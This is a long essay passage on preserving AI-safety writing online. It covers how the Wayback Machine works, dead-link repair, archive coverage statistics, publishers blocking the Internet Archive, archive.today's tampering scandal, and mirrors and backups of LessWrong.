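The Internet Archive comes closest to the institution that Willison wanted. Brewster Kahle founded it in California in 1996 as a nonprofit library, and anyone can read its snapshots for free through the Wayback Machine. Readers depend on it for Steven Kaas's blog, the old website of the Future of Humanity Institute and the FTX Future Fund's last grant lists. The collection reached a trillion pages in October 2025, according to *Wayback Machine 429* (Sakis, 2026).

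### How a page gets into the Wayback Machine

Most archived pages come from a crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and follows the links on it. It can't find a page that nothing links to, and a new page may change or disappear before the crawler reaches it.

The Internet Archive therefore takes addresses from other sources, including the news-tracking projects MediaCloud and GDELT, the stream of edits to Wikipedia, and IndexNow, a system through which websites announce new and changed pages. The Archive has also loaded recent data from Common Crawl, and volunteers such as Archive Team contribute whole sites.

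Anyone can request a snapshot of a page by entering its address in the Save Page Now form. Gwern's archiver and the WordPress plugin make these requests automatically. The Archive also offers a browser extension that shows how many snapshots of a page exist, and one commenter on croissanthology's essay uses it to watch for pages that have none.

In October 2024 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Wayback Machine was saving roughly twenty thousand URLs a second, or about a billion a day. Twenty thousand a second would actually be about 1.7 billion a day, but at either rate, people saving pages by hand can account for only a tiny part of the collection.

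The address of a snapshot consists of the Wayback Machine's domain, a 14-digit date and time, and the page's original address. A reader who types only a year in place of the full date gets the nearest snapshot. Even when the archive is offline, anyone can read the page's original address and the snapshot's date from the link.

### Repairing a dead link

Gwern demonstrates a repair on a dead link to a September 2001 message in a mailing list archive at eva.onegeek.org. Gwern sent the dead address and the date 1 January 1990 (written as 19900101) to the Internet Archive's availability interface, the lookup service that the repair script uses, and received a short block of data.

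| Item in the reply | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| available | true | The archive has a snapshot |
| status | 200 | The original server reported success when the crawler visited |
| timestamp | 20110726181638 | The crawler visited on 26 July 2011 at 18:16:38 |
| url | The snapshot's address | The replacement for the dead link |

This is the earliest snapshot, taken almost ten years after the message. The gap probably doesn't matter, because mailing-list software usually writes a page for each message once and doesn't change it. It would matter more for a blog post, which could have changed a great deal in that time.

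A crawler may keep visiting an address after the page is gone and save whatever the server returns, so the earliest snapshot is often the best. A program that requests a snapshot without specifying a date gets the most recent one, which is often the worst choice for a dead link.

The earliest snapshot is a poor choice for a page that began as a stub, or an essay that its author corrected before anyone cited it. For those, it makes more sense to request the snapshot closest to the date when the citing author wrote the link. A blogger could use each post's date, which would also come closer to the standard of Klein and colleagues, who accept only snapshots from around the time of the reference.

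The status code in the reply does not guarantee a good copy. If a crawler received a soft 404 (an error page sent with a success code) in 2011, it recorded a success, and the interface still returns that code. Gwern therefore recommends the automatic method for addresses that already have an acceptable snapshot.

Gwern's example script also has a bug. It leaves a link unchanged only if the result is "null", meaning that the Archive has no snapshot. If the Archive's server returns an error page instead of data, the result is empty, and the script replaces the dead address with nothing. Anyone who uses the script should add a check for empty results, particularly now that the Archive turns away many automated requests.

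Wikipedia's editors use the same approach on a much larger scale. Their programs InternetArchiveBot and WaybackMedic search for dead references and add links to snapshots. According to the Internet Archive, the Turn All References Blue project has fixed more than 30 million links on hundreds of wikis this way.

### How much of the dead web the archive holds

Pew's researchers gave the Internet Archive the addresses from their 2024 study, and Sawood Alam looked up each one in the Wayback Machine. Alam calls a page "rescued" if it is dead but archived, "endangered" if it is live but not archived, and "vanished" if it is neither live nor archived.

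The summary at the top of Alam's post says that the archive has rescued roughly 15% of the dead pages. This understates the result, because the 15% is a share of all the pages sampled from 2013, living and dead. Pew found 38% of them dead, and the archive had about 38% of those, so

0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14

which Alam gives as about 15%. Out of 100 pages from 2013, then, 62 still worked, about 15 survived only as snapshots, and 23 or so were gone. A reader who trusted the summary would expect to find about one dead page in seven, when the true figure is more than one in three. The Internet Archive's help page for publishers repeats the mistake.

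Pew's 25% figure covers pages from all eleven years. About half of the dead pages were in the archive. The table gives the results for each sample. Its last column is calculated from the other two or taken from Alam's text. Alam counts slightly more dead pages than Pew did.

| Sample | Dead | Dead but archived | Share of dead pages archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages from 2013 | 38% | about 15% | about 38% |
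| Common Crawl pages from 2013 to 2023 | 27% | 13% | about 48% |
| All of Pew's pages, including news, government and Wikipedia references | 26% | 16% | about 62% |
| Outside links in New York Times pages from 2013 | 40% | 38% | 96% |

The 96% figure is probably too high for links in general. Alam took the Times pages from the Wayback Machine, and a crawler that saves a page is likely to save the pages it links to. The figures for recent Common Crawl pages are also inflated, because the Archive has imported Common Crawl's own data from those years. It therefore holds almost every dead page from the last three years of the sample. The 2013 row avoids this problem and is likely the best guide to an ordinary old page.

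Of the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's full set, 56% were live and archived, 18% were live but not archived, 16% were dead but archived, and 10% were dead and not archived. The archive thus held about 76% of the live pages but only 62% of the dead ones. Short-lived pages may disappear before a crawler arrives, and obscure pages may be both more likely to die and less likely to be crawled. An author who checks how many of their working links have snapshots today will therefore overestimate how many they could recover later.

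Coverage seems to have improved since the early 2010s. Gwern cites a 2012 estimate by Ainsworth and colleagues that public archives had copied fewer than 35% of common web pages, typically only once. The comparable share of Pew's addresses is 72%, but the sampling methods differ so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Alam also counted a page as rescued if it had any snapshot. Nobody checked whether the snapshots contained the text, so some may show only error notices. On the other hand, Alam searched only the Wayback Machine, and smaller archives may hold some of the vanished pages.

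These results allow a rough estimate for AI safety blogs. If four in ten outside links from 2013 are dead, and the archive has between 38% and 96% of the missing pages, then between 2% and 25% of that year's outside links are dead and have no archived copy. Slate Star Codex is probably towards the lower end, given its many technically skilled readers. A blog with few readers could easily be near the upper end.

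### Snapshots that fail when a reader needs them

Many modern pages load almost empty, and a script then fetches the text. If a crawler saves the page without running the script, the snapshot lacks that text. Gwern considers the Internet Archive's crawlers too simple for much of the modern web, because they generally don't run scripts or wait for images that load late. The Archive itself lists script-heavy pages among the obstacles it faces, along with login pages, paywalls and sites that block bots.

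A snapshot can also contain a login page instead of the text. Gwern ran into this while studying an adults-only Reddit forum about darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods online. Reddit showed the forum's pages only to browsers with a cookie confirming the visitor's age. The Archive's crawlers didn't have the cookie and kept saving the login page, so an author who only counted snapshots would have thought the forum had been archived.

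The hardest failure to notice occurs when a snapshot still loads files from the original server. A website called Climbing Mount Improbable had gone offline, but its snapshot in the Wayback Machine seemed to work. While preparing to host a copy that search engines could find, Gwern discovered that the snapshot was fetching everything from the developer's Amazon storage. The developer hadn't yet deleted the files, but might do so on noticing the bill. Gwern copied them all before that happened; otherwise the snapshot would one day have stopped working, with no way to restore it.

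Anyone can check whether a snapshot still depends on the original site by opening it and using the browser's developer tools to list the servers that supply its files. If any belong to the original site, the snapshot is incomplete.

Even a perfect snapshot is hard to find without the page's old address, because the Archive keeps the Wayback Machine's pages out of search engines. Someone who remembers a phrase from a lost blog post can't find the snapshot by searching the web for that phrase. This is one of Gwern's reasons for hosting copies of archived pages.

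The archive sometimes shows no captures of a page it has saved. A user of Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for libraries and other institutions, looked for a university library's home page and saw "0 captures". Sarah explains in *Impact of bots on Wayback?* that the captures might appear if the user waits and reloads the page. The service's status page attributed the problem to disruption by bots.

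### Is the Internet Archive a single point of failure?

An author who replaces 500 dead links with links to Internet Archive snapshots now depends on one organisation for pages that were once spread across many servers. Gwern thinks this is dangerous and calls the Archive rickety and underfunded. Its servers appear to have few backups and are sometimes offline. A mirror supposedly existed in Egypt in the 2000s, but Gwern has heard nothing about it for a decade. Gwern takes little comfort in the Archive's long record of reliable service, because the music site What.cd and the book site Library.nu were also reliable until they closed for good.

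Gwern's other complaint is about management. The Archive lends scanned books, and it used to lend only a fixed number of copies of each, usually one, with a waiting list. Publishers tolerated this without accepting that it was legal. In March 2020 the Archive suspended the waiting lists for millions of books because of the pandemic, and called the result the National Emergency Library. Major publishers sued, challenging both the emergency scheme and digital lending as a whole. Gwern was so dismayed that the Archive hadn't expected this that Gwern stopped donating. Gwern argues that an organisation that could make such a mistake and keep the same leaders might make another.

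Much of this is an outsider's judgment, and the Archive does not seem to have replied to Gwern directly. In 2024, attackers flooded its servers with requests in a denial-of-service attack. On the third day, the Internet Archive reported that its collections were safe but that service was inconsistent. The statement covered only that attack and did not establish how many copies of the data exist. Alam names limited resources as one reason the Archive can't save every page, which partly supports Gwern's point about money.

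The lawsuit did less damage than Gwern feared. The Archive lost its appeal in September 2024 and didn't take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling against its book lending stands. The case concerned scanned books, and the Wayback Machine has continued to operate.

A month after the appeal, hackers obtained information about the Archive's users, 31 million of them according to a headline listed in Gwern's *‘Internet archiving’ directory*. A denial-of-service attack then took the whole site offline. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Wayback Machine was back within about a week, while most of the Archive's other services were still down. Until it returned, all links to its snapshots failed, whatever sites the pages had come from.

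Gwern asks whether a random Archive link will work in twenty years. If the Archive had a 2% chance each year of failing permanently, the answer would be

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

If somebody unconnected with the Archive held a second copy with the same risk of loss, the chance that at least one copy survived would rise to 89%. Nobody knows the true risk, but a second copy would help considerably at any plausible value. The benefit is smaller if both copies depend on the same people or money.

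Heavy automated use is a more immediate problem than closure. On a holiday weekend in May 2023, a flood of requests for the Archive's texts brought down the site. The Desk (2023) reported that the Archive first blamed an AI company and then said the source might have been "just an eager user".

The floods of requests had become worse by September 2026. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, apologised that the Archive's defences were locking out real readers, who saw code 429, "Too Many Requests". The server counts requests by internet address, so people who share an address through a company network or a VPN can use up each other's allowance. Sakis describes a reader who triggered the block at home by moving the mouse across the calendar of snapshots, which sent a separate request for each date. Typing the year and the page's address avoids the calendar. Graham didn't say who was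 behind the floods. Commenters suspected companies that sell scraped pages and turn to the Wayback Machine when the original site blocks them, but had no proof.

### Reddit and news publishers block the crawlers

Some website owners suspect the same thing and have started to block the Archive. In August 2025 Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine. *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025) quotes The Verge's report that the Archive would no longer be able to save Reddit's posts, comments or profiles, only its home page. This matters for the AI safety record because people also discuss AI safety on Reddit. For instance, Gwern's explanation of preemptive archiving was a Reddit post that a later reader could open only through the Internet Archive. The Archive might have no copy of a similar post written now.

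News publishers followed, using different methods. The New York Times blocks the Archive's crawlers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. A spokesperson said that the Wayback Machine gave AI companies access to Times articles without authorisation. The Guardian still allows crawling but keeps its content out of the Archive's API and filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Its home and topic pages remain visible.

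The Guardian's Robert Hahn was more worried about the Internet Archive's API, which supplies structured data, than about the Wayback Machine itself. He called the Wayback Machine "less risky" in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Link-repair scripts also rely on an API, so they may well find nothing for a dead Guardian link even where a snapshot exists.

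Most of the other publishers use robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner names crawlers and the pages they should avoid. In January 2026 Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of them, so one company's policy accounted for roughly 190 sites. Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* that the total had reached 382 by May, including 342 local news sites.

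Part of this apparent 58% rise in under five months could come from a wider search. Between the two counts, the reporters added more crawler names to their list and checked some sites that weren't in the original database. The trend is probably real, since several large newspaper chains are involved, but the rate is uncertain.

Some of the blocks may also have no effect. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine doesn't use three of the crawler names commonly associated with it. One is "ia_archiverbot", which 23 major news sites disallow, according to an analysis that WIRED cites. Deck and Tameez counted sites that disallow another of the unused names, because those publishers were trying to keep the Archive out. Their figure is therefore a better measure of publishers' intentions than of lost coverage.

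Even a correct robots.txt entry is only a request, so archives that comply may lose access while scrapers that ignore it continue. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, the Journal's owner, has disallowed all crawlers by default since May 2026. The company lists more than 60 exceptions, including three for OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now have a default ban. Such a ban also applies to small archives that the publisher has never heard of.

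Reuters is among that 2%. Its reporting is the main public evidence that the US Commerce Department deleted its announcement about AI security tests in May 2026. If Reuters moves or changes its article, an archive that obeyed the ban would have no copy.

Publishers and the Internet Archive disagree about whether AI companies use the Wayback Machine as a back door to publishers' content. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks* (2026) quotes a response in which Graham called the publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded." The Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new patterns of scraping. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles through the Wayback Machine. Reddit, however, says that AI companies did take its content this way, and if so, "unfounded"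 is too strong.

A reader commenting on Graham's Techdirt article made a further objection, pointing out that in January 2026 the Archive's own robots.txt file still allowed all crawlers, including those of AI companies. The reader thought scraping could be reduced but not stopped completely. Publishers who want certainty will therefore keep blocking the Archive unless it can offer them something short of full public access, such as snapshots that become public only after some years.

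Archive Team's volunteers keep a public *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*. They and their bots revised it more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026. Authors can check it before relying on the Wayback Machine to save a page they cite.

### Archive.today, WebCite and other alternatives

For years, Archive.today was the usual second choice, partly because people used it to read paywalled articles. English Wikipedia linked to it almost 700,000 times. In 2026, its operator gave readers reason to distrust it.

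Around 11 January, Archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to attack Gyrovague, a blog by Jani Patokallio. The site's operator added a script to the page that tests whether visitors are human, and the script made each visitor's browser send requests to the blog. Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign* quotes Patokallio's description of the attack.

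Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep links to archive.today. The main argument for keeping them was that many sources existed nowhere else. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the site's operator had altered snapshots, replacing one of the operator's aliases with Patokallio's name. Tom's Hardware reports that the altered snapshots were of someone else's blog post, which Patokallio had mentioned when writing about the attack. On 20 February, the editors decided to remove the links and eventually block new ones (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*).

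In the comments on that article, one editor disagreed, knowing of only a single case of tampering, in unusual circumstances, and doubting that it showed anything about the rest of the collection. Mitchsavl answered that the operator already had a history of malicious practices, and pointed to an unapproved program that had added links to the site to Wikipedia articles years earlier. In reply to a different critic, Mitchsavl argued that an operator willing to alter snapshots in a personal feud could use a program to alter many more. No evidence of wider changes seems to have emerged. But readers can't tell from a snapshot whether somebody has edited it, so an archive's value as evidence depends on trust in the people who run it. It is now worth finding a second snapshot of a disputed quotation from an unconnected archive.

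The creator of archive.today said in 2021 that the site was "doomed to die at any moment". Wikipedia's editors suggested the Internet Archive, Megalodon and Ghost Archive as replacements, and discussed copying pages from archive.today with the scripts removed.

Smaller archives have often declined or closed. WebCite let scholars save a page when they cited it, but it has largely stopped working. Its links can consist of a short code that, like a goo.gl code, doesn't identify the page. Gwern gives the example of "5ur7ifr12", WebCite's code for a December 2010 New York Times blog post about the phone maker Palm. Peeep.us, a similar service, was defunct by 2018. Pinboard, which archived its customers' bookmarks, was neglected after about 2017, and by mid-2022 errors were routine.

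Perma.cc takes the same approach as WebCite but has institutional support. It grew out of work on dead links in legal citations by Kendra Albert and Jonathan Zittrain, one of the Harvard researchers who later studied the Times links. An author saves a page while writing and cites a short link to the snapshot. This suits a court opinion or an academic paper, which the author can't easily correct later. Because the short link also uses a code, a careful author gives the original address beside it.

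Common Crawl sometimes has a page that the Wayback Machine missed. Its files are hard for most people to search, but Crawlback's *Common Crawl archive search* finds the saved copies of a web address and displays their HTML. It doesn't reproduce the whole working page, but readers looking for an old blog post usually need only the plain text. A search can take more than twenty minutes because Common Crawl limits the rate of requests.

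## Mirrors and backups of LessWrong

LessWrong probably holds more of the AI safety record than any other site. It hosts users' posts since 2009, Yudkowsky's earlier posts from Overcoming Bias, the pages from Arbital and the old wiki, and full copies of many essays from personal blogs. The research dataset *lesswrong 260509* contains 45,933 public posts and 906,338 comments downloaded from the site in May 2026.

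The posts average 1,324 words and total about 61 million, while the comments average 106 words and total about 96 million. Around three fifths of the text is therefore in the comments, which books of LessWrong essays mostly leave out. The earliest comment dates from November 2006, more than two years before LessWrong opened, evidently because readers' comments on Overcoming Bias moved along with Yudkowsky's posts. About 3% of the posts are missing their author's name, and at least some of these are old imports.

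### Crossposts and bare links

Three of the five most prolific authors in the dataset, Zvi Mowshowitz, Jeff Kaufman and Katja Grace, crosspost to LessWrong from their personal blogs. Together they wrote 2,542 posts, or 5.5% of the total. Bloggers usually crosspost to find more readers, but crossposting also leaves the full text in two places, so an essay remains available if one of the sites goes offline.

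LessWrong labels a post a "linkpost" when its author enters an outside address in the editor. The author can paste the whole essay below the link or leave the space empty. If the space is empty and the outside blog disappears, LessWrong has only a title, a dead link and perhaps a long discussion of an essay that nobody can read. In the dataset, 5,516 posts (12%) have an outside address, but nobody seems to have counted how many also include the full text.

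Even a full crosspost lacks the blog's comments, and it may fall out of date if the author corrects the blog post but forgets to update the LessWrong version.

Copyright is less of an obstacle to crossposting than to copying other people's pages. LessWrong's terms of use let authors keep the rights to their posts, so they can publish the same text elsewhere. The terms also gave MIRI, the site's original owner, permission to back up the site and transfer it to somebody else. A new operator could therefore take over the posts without asking thousands of authors, but a stranger who had only saved a copy would not have that permission.

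### Sites that depend on LessWrong's server

GreaterWrong is mainly another way to read LessWrong, though people often call it a mirror. Its creator, who uses the name "clone of saturn", announced it in early 2018 in *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*. When a reader opens a post there, GreaterWrong's server requests the text and comments from LessWrong's API and formats them as a web page. Readers can log in with their LessWrong passwords because both sites use the same user accounts. Clone of saturn and Said Achmiz maintain the site independently of the LessWrong team, according to Bloom in *GreaterWrong Meta*, but it relies on LessWrong for its data.

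A limit on LessWrong's server showed how closely GreaterWrong depends on it. To protect its database from slow requests, LessWrong restricted one type of query to about the 2,000 most recent comments. Readers who paged back through recent comments on GreaterWrong got an error at the same point. A site with its own full copy could have shown them the older comments.

If LessWrong's server stopped, GreaterWrong might still show some pages it had stored recently. A member of the LessWrong team once listed GreaterWrong among the places that already collect the site's public conversations. But nobody seems to have published details of a complete copy there, so it would be unwise to count on one.

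Issa Rice built another reader for LessWrong and the EA Forum, and described it in *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (2018). Adding "format=queries" to one of its URLs shows the requests behind the page. One listing, for example, requests 50 posts and the ten latest comments from the forum. Viewing these requests is a good way to learn how the API works, but the reader's pages would be empty if LessWrong's server didn't respond.

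GreaterWrong can help when the problem is the code of LessWrong's pages rather than the site's data. In 2020 a user asked, in *can i archive content from lesswrong com on the wayback*, why snapshots of LessWrong didn't display properly. A team member explained that the Wayback Machine was running the page's code, which then tried to contact servers that didn't exist. The EA Forum seemed to have the same fault, since it used a version of the same software. The team member suggested archiving GreaterWrong's pages until somebody fixed the problem.

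Once the Internet Archive has saved a GreaterWrong page, the snapshot works without either site. A reader with a dead LessWrong link can therefore look for snapshots under both domains, which use the same path for a post. A LessWrong snapshot that looks broken may still contain the essay, because the server sends the text as plain HTML before the page's JavaScript runs. Turning off JavaScript in the browser may be enough to show the text.

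Somebody with a copy of the data could also replace LessWrong's server. A commenter on Rice's tutorial described Accordius, a program that imitates the LessWrong API and can run alongside GreaterWrong's software on an old netbook. Accordius was about 95% compatible with the API before a large update in October 2018. A current version would need more work, but LessWrong's own code is public, so the software is easier to replace than the posts.

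### Copies that would still open

Yudkowsky's Sequences are the best protected part of the collection. *Rationality*, the 2015 e-book, contains 333 of the essays, edited and rearranged. Achmiz's readthesequences.com is a separate web edition of the book. It loads nothing from LessWrong, and readers can download the whole site as one compressed file. According to Yudkowsky's *About this Site* (2015), the book has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share it noncommercially, so volunteers can host more copies without asking permission.

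The book only partly replaces the posts. The scraper Alexandros ran in 2011 went through 702 of Yudkowsky's posts, more than twice as many as the book contains. Yudkowsky also revised the essays, so a historian who wants to know what readers saw in 2007 needs the original posts.

These sites are also less independent of one another than they appear. Achmiz co-maintains GreaterWrong, produced readthesequences.com and wrote much of gwern.net's code. The contact details on readthesequences.com suggest that Achmiz uses the name Obormot, which matches the domain of the 2019 Arbital mirror. Copies on different domains may therefore rely on the same volunteer to renew the domains and fix the servers.

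Printed books can preserve posts without a server. *Less Wrong*, a page of personal notes, describes a boxed set of 41 essays from 2018, some with comments and reviews. LessWrong users chose the essays by vote from more than 2,000 posts, so the set preserves about 2% of that year's posts. It also favours posts that were already popular, a bias that croissanthology worried about in copies made by readers.

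Individual readers also make smaller collections. One put selections from LessWrong and the MIRI blog into e-books for a Kindle and shared them in *epubs of miri blog archives and selected lw sequences*. The same person made an e-book of nearly all of Gwern's essays and joked that it was out of date within a day. In 2026 Wei Dai released *LessWrong/EAF Power Reader and User Archive (userscript)*, a browser script that can save everything one user has written on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The script could preserve a little-known author's work if even one reader runs it.

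Research datasets also serve as copies of LessWrong. The May 2026 download omits the wiki and short posts, but it records which comments reply to which and, where available, a post's ID on both the old site and the new one. Someone could use this information to rebuild discussions and redirect links from before 2018.

### The complaint about blocked download tools

In November 2023 a user tried to copy LessWrong for offline reading with wget, a standard program for downloading whole sites. The server returned a 403 "Forbidden" error. It returned the same error to curl, another common download tool, even for the home page. The user could still read the site in a browser, so the block affected the people most likely to make a backup.

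A team member replied that a firewall rule from Amazon, which hosts the site, had bad default settings and that the team would fix it soon. Until then, the user could get through by changing the name that the program sent to the server. The team member asked people to use their own name or their project's, so that the team could identify them, and to make requests slowly. Others recommended copying GreaterWrong, after asking its operators, because its simpler pages are easier to save.

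The block seems to have been accidental and is probably gone. LessWrong now publishes instructions for AI agents and other automated readers, including example curl commands. Most pages have a plain-text version, and programs can request a post's comments separately. But lists return at most 100 items per request, and no single file contains the whole site, so anyone who wants a complete copy still has to write a program to collect it.

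### The 2026 discussion of backups

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that had found large numbers of unknown security flaws in software. The next day RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, published *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026), which warned users not to keep sensitive information in drafts or private messages. The small team, part of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, often chooses speed over security, which RobertM thought was reasonable. The team had no immediate plans to change anything.

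RobertM wrote mainly about leaks of private data, but a commenter asked whether LessWrong had "air gapped" backups (copies on devices with no network connection) in case somebody with a grudge tried to destroy every record. A team member answered that there were "many many backups of public content", including copies at the Internet Archive, archive.is and in private hands. The team member didn't think there was an offline backup of private content, although old copies of the database probably existed on some cloud drives or an old laptop.

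This implies that the team had no deliberate offline copy of the full database, since such a copy would include the private content. The public backups are also weaker than the answer suggests. archive.is is another address for Archive.today, whose operator had altered snapshots earlier that year. Web archives hold individual pages, so rebuilding a forum from them would take far longer than restoring a database.

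In an earlier discussion, the team said that it backed up the database every night and stored the copies with Amazon, which also hosted the site. These backups protect against a failed disk or a mistaken deletion. They may not protect against an intruder who gains control of the Amazon account, depending on whether its users can delete the backups.

In 2024 an attacker used an old Amazon key belonging to the team to generate millions of tokens of text from Claude models at the team's expense. The team found no specific sign that the attacker had read users' data, but admitted that most ways of obtaining the key would also have exposed the database password. It replaced the passwords and keys afterwards.

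In a comment on RobertM's post, Gwern called the LessWrong team's attitude too complacent and proposed emailing users an export of their old private messages, then deleting the messages from the site. From then on, LessWrong would delete messages after a year of inactivity. Gwern also wrote that offline backups "should go without saying and already exist". Another commenter, a team member, said that losing old messages would be very annoying and put the chance of an attacker publishing them below 5%, but was open to Gwern's plan if other platforms began to suffer such leaks.

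Another commenter recommended a routine that any small site could afford, using about five USB drives, each labelled with the date of its latest backup. The owner tests the oldest drive, overwrites it with a new backup, and every year or so retires one drive permanently. An intruder can't reach the unplugged drives, and because their backups have different dates, damage that goes unnoticed for a few weeks doesn't spoil them all.

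Some people wanted a way to delete all their data. RobertM answered that this would take many months of programming and couldn't remove public posts from other people's copies. One user urged the team to keep resisting such requests because deleting posts creates dead links. That user had saved 63 LessWrong addresses, 26 of them in the old format, and tried one in each format. Both worked, and the old-format one still opened a comment from 2010.

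### One maintained site or many scattered copies

That user's test is good evidence for keeping sources on one maintained site. A PDF on somebody's disk may preserve the same comment, but nothing links to it, so most people will never know it exists. LessWrong also has search and a large readership. Its email list of selected posts had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and its annual review invites users to discuss posts that are at least eleven months old. Readers who return to old posts can notice broken links and missing pictures while somebody can still repair them.

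Concentrating the record on one site means that a single attack, funding crisis or bad decision could affect all of it at once. LessWrong depends on donations, many of them from a few large funders. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone had given LessWrong and Lightcone more than $2.3 million. The FTX Future Fund was another supporter until the fund collapsed that November. An intruder could also change old posts instead of deleting them, and without an independent copy nobody could prove what the original text was.

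A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that 100 essays are on 100 separate blogs, each with the 4.5% yearly risk of loss that fits the Common Crawl pages from 2013. Suppose also that LessWrong has a 2% yearly risk of closing for good, a figure chosen only for illustration. If all these failures are independent, an essay that is in both places has a chance of surviving 20 years of

1 − (1 − 0.955^20) × (1 − 0.98^20) ≈ 80%

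| Where the 100 essays are | Average number left after 20 years | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on their authors' blogs | 40 | Almost none |
| Only on LessWrong | 67 | 33% |
| On both | 80 | Almost none |

On these assumptions, keeping essays only on LessWrong would save more of them on average than keeping them on scattered blogs, but with a one in three chance of losing them all. Crossposting would save more on average than either and be less likely to lose everything than LessWrong alone. Relying on LessWrong is therefore mainly a problem where it has replaced the original, as with Arbital and the old wiki, and much less of a problem where a blogger has used it for a second copy.

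The two approaches can also be combined. nLab, a wiki for mathematics and physics, has one main site that readers link to, but its maintainers try to keep backups in several places. Williamson (2018) called regular database backups in different locations the most important protection against disaster, built a password-protected way to download a backup, and asked for volunteers to download one regularly. LessWrong could make the same request, but it would first have to remove the private messages and drafts from the files, or trust every volunteer with them.
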